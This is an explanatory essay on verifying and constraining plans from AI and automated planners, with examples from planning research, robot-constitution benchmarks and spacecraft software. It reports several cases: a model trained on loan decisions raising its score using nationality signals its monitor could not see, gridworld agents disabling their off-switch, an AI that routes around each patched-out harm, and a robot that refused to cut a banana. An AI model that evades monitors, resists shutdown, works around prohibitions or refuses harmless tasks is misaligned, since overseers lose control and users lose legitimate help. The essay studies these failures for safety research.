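Some safety rules concern how people do a job. A hospital might require every action in a treatment plan to belong to an approved procedure, which makes the plan hierarchical. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* proves that checking such plans is NP-complete even for very simple problems. A list of 30 actions might mix steps from three procedures, and the checker has to work out which procedure each step belongs to. Finding a hierarchical plan of limited length is also NP-complete, so checking is not clearly easier.

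Lin, Olz and colleagues prove that if the recipes have blanks to fill in, such as "any pump" or "any drain", checking a plan is at least as hard as Bylander's original problem of finding one. But if every recipe fixes a strict order and steps from different recipes aren't mixed together, a computer can check the plan quickly, much as it would check a sentence against the rules of a grammar. For recipes without blanks, checking is also quick if the planner supplies its breakdown of which step belongs to which procedure, but not if it supplies only a list of actions.

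### What buyers don't notice

Yudkowsky claims that people can't judge a plan that relies on facts they don't know, and this claim doesn't depend on complexity theory. He also argues that if people can fully understand an AI's plans in a field in advance, the AI must be much weaker than people in that field.

Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that this is "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He thinks experience in almost every field of research and development shows that checking is much easier than generating. When a reader asked for examples, he said it's easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, easier to confirm that general relativity explains what physicists observe than to invent it, and easier to test a graphics chip than to build one. He also said his main hopes for making AI safe don't depend on this claim.

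Many of these checks involve trying things out. Engineers can run a chip, and physicists have had more than a century to compare relativity with observations. Christiano made his claim about software on the condition that the reviewer can use the program, get clear explanations and have the programmer write good tests. Someone checking plan A has to judge it before anyone carries it out, because trying it could poison the town. They can still run smaller tests, such as sampling the water, but only once they suspect something might be in it.

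Wentworth takes up this difficulty in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*. He says that if he researched his keyboard, carpet, refrigerator or other purchases in depth, he would usually find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. He didn't know to look for these flaws when he bought the products, so the manufacturers had little reason to remove them. One of his examples, which he and Christiano had already argued about, is the portable air conditioner with a single hose. It blows air out of the house, which draws warm air in from outside. Wentworth expects that people who delegate work to AI will get results with flaws they similarly fail to notice.

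One commenter replied that a product can have room for improvement and still be well worth buying. When this commenter researched popular products, most of the surprises were good, such as clever features that a buyer would never have thought of. This reply is reasonable for refrigerators, since one with a hidden flaw still keeps food cold. It is less reassuring about plans, because plan A also does what the manager wants. Wentworth's examples show that flaws often get past buyers, but those flaws are mostly mild, and we can't learn from them how often an expert looking for dangerous flaws would miss them.

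Another commenter pointed out that a writer can keep to methods they understand, while a checker has to deal with whatever plan they are given. That is why programmers often find it easier to write code than to check somebody else's. A checker can refuse anything unclear or ask for an explanation, though some good plans will be lost that way. If the engineer asked where the drains go, this would protect the manager from a plan that mentions only "existing site drainage". It wouldn't help with a plan that seems clear to an engineer who hasn't heard about the leak.

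### Questions with no exact form

Some people in these discussions thought the theory of NP supported Christiano, since solutions to NP problems are by definition easy to check. Wentworth answered that most real problems aren't in NP. For example, he can't write a formula that is true only if a particular refrigerator is the best one for him by his long-term values. He also couldn't check an AI's proof that it is, because he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the proof describes them correctly.

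His other examples are about missing information. Suppose 100 workers each make one part of a product that fails if any part is faulty, and testing the whole product in advance is impractical. If it fails, a worker may not be able to tell even afterwards whether their own part caused the failure. In another example, someone receives a large piece of code from a contractor. Describing exactly what the code should do, in a form that a computer can check, may take as much work as writing it.

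A commenter objected that choosing a refrigerator isn't a hard problem in the mathematical sense because it isn't a mathematical problem. Complexity theory concerns exactly stated tasks. If Wentworth could write a program that scored refrigerators by his long-term values, he could run it on every model in the shop and buy the one with the highest score. The hard part is writing the program, and complexity classes don't measure how hard that is.

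I find no answer to this objection in the theorems, and it weakens the use of complexity theory on both sides.

 

Somebody must list the relevant facts, the effects of each action and the outcomes that count as harmful before "Is plan A safe?" becomes an exact question. A computer can then check the plan in all 1,048,576 situations, but if the list doesn't mention solvent, the plan will pass in every one. The engineer's most valuable contribution may be to think of the solvent, which takes a different skill from checking a plan against a list.

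### When most proposals are harmful

Even a good checker can pass a worrying share of harmful plans if it sees many of them. Suppose that 20 harmful plans and 2 safe ones meet an ambitious target. The checker misses 5 per cent of harmful plans and passes every safe one. On average, one harmful plan passes beside the two safe ones, so over many such requests a third of the plans that pass are harmful. In general,

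$$\frac{\text{harmful plans passed}}{\text{safe plans passed}} = \frac{N_H}{N_B} \times \frac{m}{s}$$

where $N_H$ and $N_B$ are now the numbers of harmful and harmless plans that reach the checker, $m$ is the share of harmful plans it misses and $s$ is the share of harmless plans it passes. The result depends as much on the proposals as on the checker:

| Plans proposed | Harmful plans missed | Harmful share of plans that pass |
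|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 200 safe | 5% | 0.5% |
| 20 harmful, 2 safe | 5% | 33% |
| 200 harmful, 2 safe | 5% | 83% |
| 20 harmful, 2 safe | 0.1% | 1% |

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for ambitious goals. The same checker could be good enough for cloning DNA, where most proposals are probably harmless, but not for a much more ambitious project.

How people choose among the plans that pass also matters. Suppose the harmful plans are all cheaper than the safe ones, as plan A is, and the user always takes the cheapest plan that passes. The user then picks a harmful plan whenever at least one of the 20 harmful plans passes. If the checker's mistakes are independent, the probability of this is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 per cent. If all 20 share one hidden danger, so that the checker catches either all or none, the probability is only 5 per cent.

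### Recognising a danger and finding it

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of $m$ and $s$. In tests by Farag and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro judged single household actions, missing 0.8 per cent of the unsafe ones and rejecting nearly a quarter of the safe ones. If a checker judged whole plans equally well, the harmful share in the example would fall from 91 per cent to about 10 per cent.

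Whole plans are harder to check, though. Suppose a checker examined each step of a 22-step household plan separately and wrongly rejected a quarter of the safe steps, with each error independent of the others. It would approve only about one completely safe plan in 560, and people would soon ignore or loosen the check. A model that recognises dangerous actions better than it writes safe plans may therefore still be bad at checking whole plans.

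The laboratory tests by Sun and colleagues are closer to Wentworth's concern. GPT-5.2 scored about 23 points lower when it had to find the hazards itself than on multiple-choice questions, while people scored only about 5 points lower. The two kinds of task are scored differently, so the gaps are only a rough guide, but they suggest that people can find familiar dangers without much prompting. The tests don't show whether people could find dangers that depend on science they haven't learned.

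Checkers also reject good work. In the trial by Wu and colleagues, doctors left out many of GPT-5.4's good recommendations. Training can also make flaws harder to find. In the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, signals of nationality that the monitor couldn't see were enough to raise the model's score, though nobody had asked the model to fool the monitor.

### Proofs that a machine can check

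Mathematics is the most favourable case for checking. AI systems now write long proofs in formal languages such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, so mathematicians don't have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning. A proof can also cover infinitely many cases without going through them one by one.

Human readers are less reliable than proof checkers. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians generally accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found the faulty step, which a proof checker would have rejected.

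People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because a valid proof of the wrong theorem doesn't help them. In mathematics, this usually means reading a statement and some definitions that are far shorter than the proof. For an open-ended plan, the statement has to describe part of the world, including drains, solvents and the people who drink the water, and no program can confirm from logic alone that the description is accurate.

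Formal proof can still reduce how much the engineer has to check. A planner could prove that plan A harms nobody if the flood water is clean, the pumps work and the drain isn't blocked. The engineer could then skip the proof, read the three assumptions and test whether the water is clean.

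## Whether a list of safety rules can catch harms nobody foresaw

Once an engineer has found solvent in one flooded warehouse, a software company can write a rule that its planning tool applies to every later flood. In the 1990s, researchers worked out how to build such rules into planners, and a computer can check them very quickly. Harms that nobody had in mind when writing the rules are harder to catch.

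### How a planner repairs a plan that breaks a rule

In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried to give classical planners a similar rule. They worried about machines that carry out orders too literally. A construction robot might fill a pothole but leave the steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A program told to free disk space might delete irreplaceable files.

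They proposed two kinds of rule. A `dont-disturb` rule names a condition that no step of the plan may make false. A `restore` rule names a condition that the plan may change along the way but should restore by the end, as when a program unpacks a compressed file to search it and then compresses it again. A `dont-disturb` rule overrides the user's goal, so the planner must refuse any job that it can't do without breaking one. The user's goal overrides `restore` rules.

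Both kinds judge the plan against the world as it was when the order came. If $W_0$ is that starting state and $W_j$ the state after step $j$, a plan satisfies `dont-disturb` for condition $C$ when

$$W_0 \models C \;\Rightarrow\; W_j \models C \quad \text{for every step } j$$

where $\models$ means that the condition on its right is true in the state on its left.

The planner tests each action before adding it to the plan. Suppose the rule is "the river is clean or the waterworks has shut its intake", and pumping into the drain makes the river dirty if the flood water is contaminated. The planner has four ways to respond:

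- *Disavow.* If the river was dirty to begin with, pumping breaks nothing, and the action can stay.
- *Confront.* The harm depends on contamination, so the planner adds a step that cleans the water before pumping.
- *Evade.* The planner arranges for the waterworks to shut its intake.
- *Refuse.* The planner drops the pumping and looks for another way to dry the building, such as tankers.

In Weld and Etzioni's example, a program plans to delete a file called `paper.tex`. The file exists and deletion always destroys it, so the program can avoid the harm only by copying the file to tape first or finding something else to delete.

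Under disavowal, if the river already contains a trace of solvent, "the river is clean" is false from the start, so plan A may add any amount. The method assumes that the planner has complete and correct information about the starting state, that only the planner's actions change the world, and that each action's description lists every fact the action changes. Because of the last assumption, whoever writes the descriptions must solve the ramification problem.

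### Rules about the order of events

Other rules concern the whole course of a plan. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, added such rules to PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems. They borrowed from temporal logic, which has operators for ideas like "always" and "at some time". A safety engineer could use one of them, `sometime-before`, to require a water test. If $S_i$ is the state at point $i$ in the plan, the rule is

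$$\text{for every } i:\quad S_i \models \text{pumping} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{there is a } j < i \text{ with } S_j \models \text{tested}$$

The rule is that somebody must have tested the water before any goes into the drain. This helps even when the tool has no record of the leak. But a plan that tests the water, finds solvent and pumps it anyway also satisfies the rule, so the engineer should have written "tested and found clean".

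PDDL3 also allows soft rules, which the planner may break for a penalty. If the penalty for polluting the river is too low, plan A still scores better than the tankers. The total penalty also depends on how the soft rules are grouped. Gerevini and Long explain that one preference for all tourists to visit Paris counts as a single violation however many of them miss it, while a separate preference for each tourist counts every miss. If a planner had one preference covering all the wells in a district, a plan that polluted one well could pollute the rest with no further penalty.

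### Gaps in the model and gaps in the rules

A rule can only catch effects that the tool's model represents. If the model's description of pumping ends at the drain, a rule about the river never applies, however well it is worded. The manager therefore depends on both a list of rules and a list of effects, and a gap in either lets plan A through.

Suppose the effects are all there and the company forbids the storm drain. The tool then moves to the cheapest plan the rules still permit:

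| Where the water goes | Cost | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Storm drain | $2,000 | Yes |
| Neighbour's ditch | $2,300 | Yes |
| Gravel behind the car park | $2,600 | Yes |
| Disused well | $3,100 | Yes |
| Tankers | $9,000 | No |

If the company forbids the drain, the planner recommends the neighbour's ditch. If the company also forbids the ditch and the gravel, the planner recommends the well. A planner that always finds the cheapest plan is safe only if the rules cover every harmful plan that costs less than the cheapest safe one. Here that takes four rules, and the first three only make the pollution more expensive. Each rule would make a planner that picked at random from the table safer, and the same three would cut its chance of choosing a harmful plan from 80 per cent to 50.

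Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online reference work that covers AI safety, describes the same pattern in a much more powerful system. Programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it eventually plans to give them heroin. When the programmers penalise heroin, it switches to cocaine, and when they penalise every known drug, it considers inventing a new one. After later patches, it considers paying people to administer the heroin, and then advertising the drug so that people take it voluntarily.

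According to the article, this will happen if three conditions hold. The AI's search must be able to find similar options that meet the same criterion, there must be too many of these for anyone to list, and the programmers must be unable to define exactly what they value. Noughts and crosses is too simple to meet the second condition, since somebody who forbids the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. The warehouse has many more places to put water, so even a modest search can find one that the rules don't forbid. A planner that only looks up stored procedures might have no alternative to the drain and return nothing.

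Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) assumes a much more extensive search. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that resets time until the outcome its user specified occurs. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. When the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe if it is "smaller than an entire human morality".

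The Pump is so dangerous because it can reach any physically possible future and the wish favours futures that put her extremely far away. Suppose instead that the wish is only for her to be outside, and that she can get out either through a rescue by firefighters, with a 20 per cent chance, or through an explosion, with a 0.01 per cent chance. If the Pump keeps resetting until one of these happens, it will be the explosion about once in 2,000 times. Less demanding goals leave more room for ordinary solutions, although an ordinary plan, such as plan A, can still be harmful.

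In a comment on the Arbital article, Christiano agreed that maximising something while patching out bad solutions "looks totally doomed", but he doubted that sensible developers would build such a system. Ordinary planning software already minimises cost subject to rules, however, and at least one early program got round its patches. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* recalls that Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program for discovering strategies, played a naval wargame whose rules changed, and that it several times found a strategy close to the blocked one.

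### Permitting effects instead of forbidding them

The Arbital article recommends giving an AI a list of approved strategies instead of a list of forbidden ones. A planning tool could similarly have a list of permitted effects, such as a dry warehouse, full tankers and a bill of up to $10,000. Wetting a ditch isn't on the list, so the tool would reject a plan that does this, even if nobody thought about ditches when writing the list. The same goes for effects on the gravel and the well.

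This makes up for missing rules, but not for effects missing from the model. If the model describes pumping only as drying the warehouse, plan A has no unlisted effects and passes.

A list of permitted effects also blocks harmless plans if it omits any of their effects. Tankers, for example, make noise, leave tyre marks and hold up traffic. Suppose a good plan has 30 harmless effects and each has a 98 per cent chance of being on the list, independently of the others. The plan then has only a $0.98^{30}$, or about 55 per cent, chance of passing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* describes a 2018 method that reduces this problem. The agent may change some features of the world freely and has to ask its supervisor about the others. The supervisor can then approve the tyre marks, but too many questions would encourage careless approval.

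### A general penalty for side effects

Designers could avoid listing effects altogether by penalising any plan that closes off too many possibilities. Relative reachability measures how many states of the world become harder to reach. If $s$ is the state after an action and $s'$ is the baseline state, the penalty is

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s'; x) - R(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

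where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all states and $R(s; x)$, between 0 and 1, is how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$.

A simple example has four possible states: the warehouse is wet or dry, and the river is clean or polluted. People can dry the warehouse or flood it again, but they can't clean the river. All four states are reachable before anyone acts, and they still are after plan B. After plan A, the two states with a clean river can no longer be reached, so the penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. Plan B keeps the river clean but costs $7,000 more, so the tool chooses it if a penalty of 0.5 is weighted at more than $7,000.

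Relative reachability doesn't require anyone to tell the tool that clean rivers matter. It also accounts for how much damage an action does, whereas a simpler penalty for making the baseline state unreachable is the same for breaking one vase or a hundred. In a test where an agent had to push a box out of its way, relative reachability kept it from getting the box permanently stuck in a corner, but the simpler penalty did not.

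The exact calculation compares every pair of states. A world with 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states and so more than a trillion pairs.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a measure that needs far fewer comparisons, called attainable utility preservation. It asks how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a handful of other goals:

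$$R_{\text{AUP}} = R - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(\text{action}) - Q_i(\text{nothing})\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(\text{nothing})}$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $Q_i$ is the best score the agent could still get on goal $i$, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. With invented scores for three goals, the warehouse plans might look like this:

| Goal | Nobody acts | After plan A | After plan B |
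|---|---|---|---|
| Supply drinking water | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Catch fish in the river | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Store goods in the warehouse | 10 | 16 | 16 |

Plan A changes the scores by 8, 6 and 6, a total of 20 out of 30, or 0.67. Plan B changes only the last score, by 6, which gives 0.2. If the task reward is 1 for plan A and 0.8 for the more expensive plan B, and $\lambda$ is 0.67 (Turner and colleagues' default), plan A scores about 0.55 and plan B about 0.67, so the tool picks plan B, the tankers. With $\lambda$ at 0.3, it would pick plan A, the drain.

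Turner and colleagues generated their goals at random, unlike the well-chosen ones in the table, and found that as few as five were enough. So few can work because an action that breaks something valuable tends to interfere with many goals at once. They tested the method on five small grids, where an agent could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch, among other things. An agent using the full version behaved well on all five. Relative reachability, in the form they tested, failed on two. It failed on the off-switch grid because it penalises only losses, and an agent that stays switched on hasn't lost anything.

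Attainable utility preservation penalises gains too, which discourages the agent from escaping shutdown. But this penalises useful changes as well. In the table, plan B's whole penalty comes from making the warehouse usable again, which the manager wanted.

The method also has trouble with delayed harm. A version without look-ahead disabled the off-switch, because disabling it immediately was hardly different from disabling it one step later. The full version looked nine steps ahead, using a perfect model of its tiny world. If each step were a day and the solvent took ten days to reach the town, a tool with the same horizon would miss the harm. Too much caution is also a problem, since an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finished its task in these tests.

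*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts $\lambda$ during use and guarantees a limit on how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. This guarantee suits a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, but it is less reassuring to a manager who has one warehouse and only one chance to get a decision right.

### Broad principles and a language model to interpret them

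In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle, so a company can now write "avoid actions that could harm people" and rely on the model to apply the rule to specific cases, such as contaminating drinking water with solvent.

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) had AI systems write such principles for robots. They started with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. One model suggested a dangerous addition, such as a chainsaw on the table, and another edited it into the picture. The first model then wrote instructions that would be good or bad in that scene, and rules against the bad ones, such as never pointing a running chainsaw at a living being. The researchers merged the rules into "constitutions" and had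 a model look for situations in which a rule gave the wrong answer and amend the rule. For example, Asimov's First Law would forbid a robot to perform life-saving surgery, so the amended law requires it to minimise harm.

They tested these constitutions on ASIMOV, a benchmark that asks whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation and compares the answer with people's judgements. These are results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. In the last column, the researchers had told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution:

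| Constitution | Normal agreement (%) | Agreement with values reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1 | 65.1 |
| Two lines relying on the idea of a good person | 88.8 | 61.3 |
| 128 amended rules, about 298,000 characters | 87.7 | 80.9 |

When the model's own judgement was sound, a two-line constitution worked as well as one the length of a short book. The longer list of rules helped when the model's judgement was bad. A model can follow a rule like "do not leave the fenced area" without any idea of good or evil, so the rule still works when the model's values are wrong. It is hard to tell how much having a constitution helped, because the researchers asked the model a vaguer question when it had none.

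There is some evidence that such rules help in situations other than those used to generate them. Sermanet and colleagues generated all their rules from the edited photographs, yet a set of six raised Gemini's agreement from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent on situations based on hospital injury reports. The earlier caveat about the question applies here too. The accidents were also familiar ones, such as cuts, burns and falls, which probably appeared many times in the model's training data, so the result doesn't show that the rules would help it anticipate a new kind of harm.

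Interpreting the rules also introduces new mistakes. In a live demonstration, the system refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. Sermanet and colleagues accept that no constitution can be perfect, because nobody can predict all the long-term consequences of an action.

Later tests focused more on the physical situation. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced a second version of ASIMOV, which includes videos and limits specific to a robot's body. *ARC* (2026) reports that every leading model of 2025 broke such limits at least 30 per cent of the time. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, December 2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models nearly always behaved safely when the scenarios were described in writing, but they often misunderstood their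 surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same scenarios. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so this rate doesn't estimate how often that would happen in a real home.

Haiku's weakness was in how it represented the room, not in its principles about toddlers and knives, since the models handled the written versions well. A broad principle can cover a harm that nobody listed only if the model predicts that harm, so applying the principle requires the open-ended outcome model that a list of rules was supposed to make unnecessary. Specialised sites make this harder, because a model may correctly label poisoning a town as wrong but lack information about where a warehouse's drain goes. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety, concludes that general common sense isn't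 enough at such sites and that robots need knowledge of the particular field.

Uncertainty can be useful here if the model acts on it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic test (2026) measures, among other things, whether a robot's model asks for human help when it is uncertain. A planning tool that asked the manager where the drain leads would help more than one that stated a rule about rivers.

### What a rule costs

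An ordinary list of safety rules works well for some dangers in navigation software. Clearance height contributed to 17 of the navigation accidents that Lin, Kuehl and colleagues studied. A rule against sending a lorry under a bridge lower than the lorry would prevent such accidents if the map included bridge heights. The danger is well known and common enough for somebody to write the rule, and the heights are easy to measure. The rule also rejects almost no useful routes, because a lorry can't complete a route that passes under a bridge too low for it.

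Rules about rarer or less visible dangers can be expensive. In the earlier example of 1,000 flooded warehouses, 955 managers would pump the water into a drain, and five of them have missed the solvent. A ban on drains makes all 955 use tankers, at an extra $7,000 each. The ban therefore costs about $6.7 million and prevents the pollution of five rivers, which would have cost $5 million in total. It also blocks 190 harmless plans for every harmful one.

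Suppose instead that the rule requires a $200 water test that always detects solvent when it is present. Testing for all 955 managers costs $191,000, and tankers for the five with solvent add $35,000. The rule prevents the same five accidents for $226,000 and blocks no harmless plans. But whoever writes the rule has to know that flood water in warehouses may contain solvent. People often learn this kind of thing from an accident, unless they have searched for hazards beforehand.

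## Validating plans and monitoring their execution in robotics and spaceflight

A rule that requires a water test protects the town only if the plan includes the test and the crew stops when the result is bad. Roboticists and space engineers usually treat checking the plan and checking its execution as separate jobs. Plan validation uses a model to check, before anyone carries out the plan, whether it works and respects its constraints. While a person or program carries out the plan, execution monitoring compares what happens with what the plan assumed. Engineers have kept both jobs separate from planning since the early 1970s, so their work is the longest practical record of planners that leave some of the checking to others.

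### Stepping through a plan

The best-known validator is VAL, which checked several thousand plans from programs in a 2002 international planning competition. It reads a description of the actions, a starting situation with a goal, and a plan (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004, *VAL*). It then steps through the plan, testing each action's preconditions and updating the facts, and tests at the end whether the goal is true. If a plan for the truck's journey from Paris to London leaves out the loading step, VAL rejects it at the unloading step, because "package in truck" is false. VAL also tracks numbers, such as a battery's charge. If an action takes time, VAL tests the action's invariants, which are conditions that must stay true until the action ends.

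Invariants are harder to test when a quantity changes continuously. Howey and colleagues were working on operations for Beagle 2, a Mars lander whose solar panels charged its battery while other equipment drained it. The charge could dip below the safe minimum in the middle of an activity and recover by the end. One of their sample invariants shows why checking the start and the end isn't enough:

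$$t^4 - 3t + 1 > 0 \quad \text{for } t \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 3$$

The expression is 1 at the start and 73 at the end, but −1 when $t = 1$. VAL therefore has to find every point where the curve crosses zero, which it can do only for certain kinds of curve.

When a plan fails, VAL lists the conditions that would have to be true for the plan to work. For example, a factory machine might have to be on before processing starts. People generally have to decide which actions would meet these conditions and whether those actions would interfere with the rest of the plan.

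### Bugs in the validator

VAL can itself have bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that it sometimes mistook one fact for another. If an action needed the fact `P OA OB`, VAL would accept `P O AOB`, which is identical without the spaces. They used this to construct invalid plans that VAL approved. The bug had never shown up on the competition's problems.

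They wrote a replacement in Isabelle/HOL, a system for writing proofs that a computer checks. They first defined a valid plan mathematically, then wrote a fast program and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the problem is well formed and the plan meets the definition. The definition takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code for the same job in VAL, so a person can read and check it much more easily. The program ran at speeds comparable to VAL's. Abdulaziz and Koller, in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, later did the same for plans whose actions take time.

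Even with the proof, users have to trust Isabelle, the definition, and the code that reads the input files and displays the answer. They also have to trust the description of the actions, which is where plan A goes wrong.

### When the planner and validator share a model

In *Validating plans with exogenous events* (2004), Howey, Long and Fox ask whether a plan is valid "with respect to the domain model", meaning the description of how the world works. Suppose the company requires the town's water to stay safe throughout, but the warehouse tool's description of pumping doesn't mention the water. A validator using the same description would treat the water as safe throughout, as the planner did, and approve plan A. A formally verified validator would be guaranteed to approve it too.

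A validator could catch more of the planner's errors if its model were written independently. Suppose that one plan in ten has a serious effect missing from the planner's model, and that a second team, working from its own information, would miss one in ten of those effects. Using the second team's model in the validator, instead of the planner's, would then reduce the share of plans with an overlooked serious effect from one in ten to one in a hundred. Real teams often read the same manuals and miss the same effects, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

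### Language models with validators

In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models couldn't plan reliably by themselves and proposed pairing them with outside checkers such as VAL. The model generates a plan, the checkers list its errors, and the model revises it until it passes. Language models have since become much better planners. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 formal problems without outside checkers. For the other 115, a validator would still alert the user to any invalid plan.

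In the cloning tests by Sivakumar and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's success rate would have risen from 27 to 72 per cent with ten tries at each task and a checker as accurate as the test's simulator. If every attempt had the same independent 27 per cent chance of success, ten tries would have solved about 96 per cent of the tasks. The shortfall suggests that some tasks were much harder for the model than others, and more tries help little with the harder ones.

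Repeated attempts can also increase the danger if the validator has a blind spot. Suppose that 20 per cent of a tool's proposals are good, 4 per cent are harmful in a way the validator can't detect, and the validator rejects the rest. (These numbers are invented.) With one proposal per request, 4 per cent of requests end in an approved harmful plan. If the tool keeps trying until something passes, the figures become

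$$\frac{20}{20+4} \approx 83\% \text{ good}, \qquad \frac{4}{20+4} \approx 17\% \text{ harmful}$$

The user gets a good plan about four times as often and a harmful one about four times as often.

### Triangle tables

A valid plan can still fail if the world changes after the plan is checked. At the Stanford Research Institute, STRIPS wrote plans for a mobile robot, and a separate program called PLANEX carried them out. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains that PLANEX executes only the part of a plan that the task still needs and repeats steps when necessary.

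In 1972 Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, described the format that makes this possible, the triangle table. It records which facts each step needs and where those facts come from. For the truck's journey from Paris to London, the table looks like this:

| Needed for | True at the start | Made true by loading | Made true by driving | Made true by unloading |
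|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | Truck in Paris; package in Paris | | | |
| Drive | Truck in Paris; route to London | | | |
| Unload | | Package in truck | Truck in London | |
| Goal | | | | Package in London |

To decide whether it can resume at a given step, PLANEX looks at the row for that step and all the rows below it. It ignores facts that this step or a later one will make true, and the remaining facts must be true now:

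| Resume at | Facts that must be true now |
|---|---|
| Load | Truck in Paris; package in Paris; route to London |
| Drive | Truck in Paris; route to London; package in truck |
| Unload | Truck in London; package in truck |
| Nothing left to do | Package in London |

PLANEX starts at the bottom of this second list and works up until it finds a line whose facts are all true. If the package falls out in Paris, the first match is "Load", so the robot loads it again. It won't drive an empty truck to London, because the "Drive" line includes a fact that only unloading needs. If somebody else has already delivered the package, the robot stops. If the package falls out halfway, no line matches, and the robot needs a new plan.

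This method is efficient because the program checks only six facts, however much else is happening in Paris. But it doesn't check anything the plan doesn't depend on. A triangle table for plan A would include the fuel, the hose and the drain, but not the river, since no step needs clean water. If the river turned purple, PLANEX would keep pumping. Designers can fix this by making "the water entering the drain is clean" a condition of pumping, but they have to think of it first and install a sensor that can detect solvent.

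### The Remote Agent

In May 1999 NASA gave control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, to AI software called the Remote Agent. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes the software's three main parts. A planner wrote plans, an executive carried them out, and a program called Livingstone worked out from sensor readings whether the equipment was behaving as expected. If the executive couldn't complete or repair a plan, it put the spacecraft in a safe state and requested a new plan.

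Engineers also checked the Remote Agent from outside. They tested the planner on about 200 variations of its goals and starting situations, and found and fixed more than 800 bugs in six months of simulations. Software compared the commands with the spacecraft's flight rules, and engineers responsible for different parts of the spacecraft read the results of the main scenarios. A single command from the ground could shut the Remote Agent down.

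Some of the most useful corrections came from information the planner and its tests lacked. The tests assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour, which could leave the planner unable to find a plan in time. In March 1999 the project's managers ruled out switching off the camera because they worried about the effect on temperatures. The existing six-day scenario switched it off three times, so the team wrote a two-day scenario that simulated a stuck camera switch throughout, which prevented the Remote Agent from turning the camera off.

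The two-day scenario began on 17 May. By about seven the next morning, the ground team noticed that the Remote Agent hadn't stopped the engine when it should have. The plan was sound, but the executive had frozen. Two of its tasks were each waiting for a signal from the other, a situation called a deadlock. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, explain how this happened:

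1. The first task checked for new signals and found none, so it prepared to go to sleep until one arrived.
2. In the instant before it went to sleep, the second task sent a signal.
3. The first task went to sleep without registering the signal.
4. The second task waited for a reply, which the first would send only after waking up.

The programmers should have made steps 1 and 3 a "critical section", a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt. The deadlock required such unlikely timing that it hadn't occurred in more than 300 hours of testing on the ground.

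Model checking could have found the fault, because it explores every order in which tasks can take turns, including very unlikely ones. Havelund and colleagues had used it in 1997 on another part of the executive and found an error with the same pattern. After that study ended, programmers wrote the code that later failed in flight, and nobody model-checked it. After the deadlock, the model-checking group examined the source code without being told where the error was and found it over a weekend.

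The fault was in the program that carried out the plan, so no validator could have caught it by examining the plan. People on the ground caught it by comparing the engine's behaviour with the plan, and they had time to react because the spacecraft was in no danger. Programmers quickly wrote a correction, but the managers didn't send it because it hadn't been tested enough. They ran a new six-hour scenario on the uncorrected software instead, and the Remote Agent completed the remaining 30 per cent of the experiment's objectives.

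### Perseverance's AI-planned drives

For more than two years after NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, people on Earth fixed the times of its activities in advance. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) explains that Mars missions had trouble predicting how much power and other resources an activity would use, so operators relied on cautious estimates. Since 5 October 2023, the rover's On Board Planner has adjusted the schedule to current conditions and to how long activities actually take. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) reports that this has significantly reduced the rover's idle time. By December 2025, the software had carried out more than 12,000 activities over more than 700 Martian days (Chien, 2026, *Trusted AI on Mars*).

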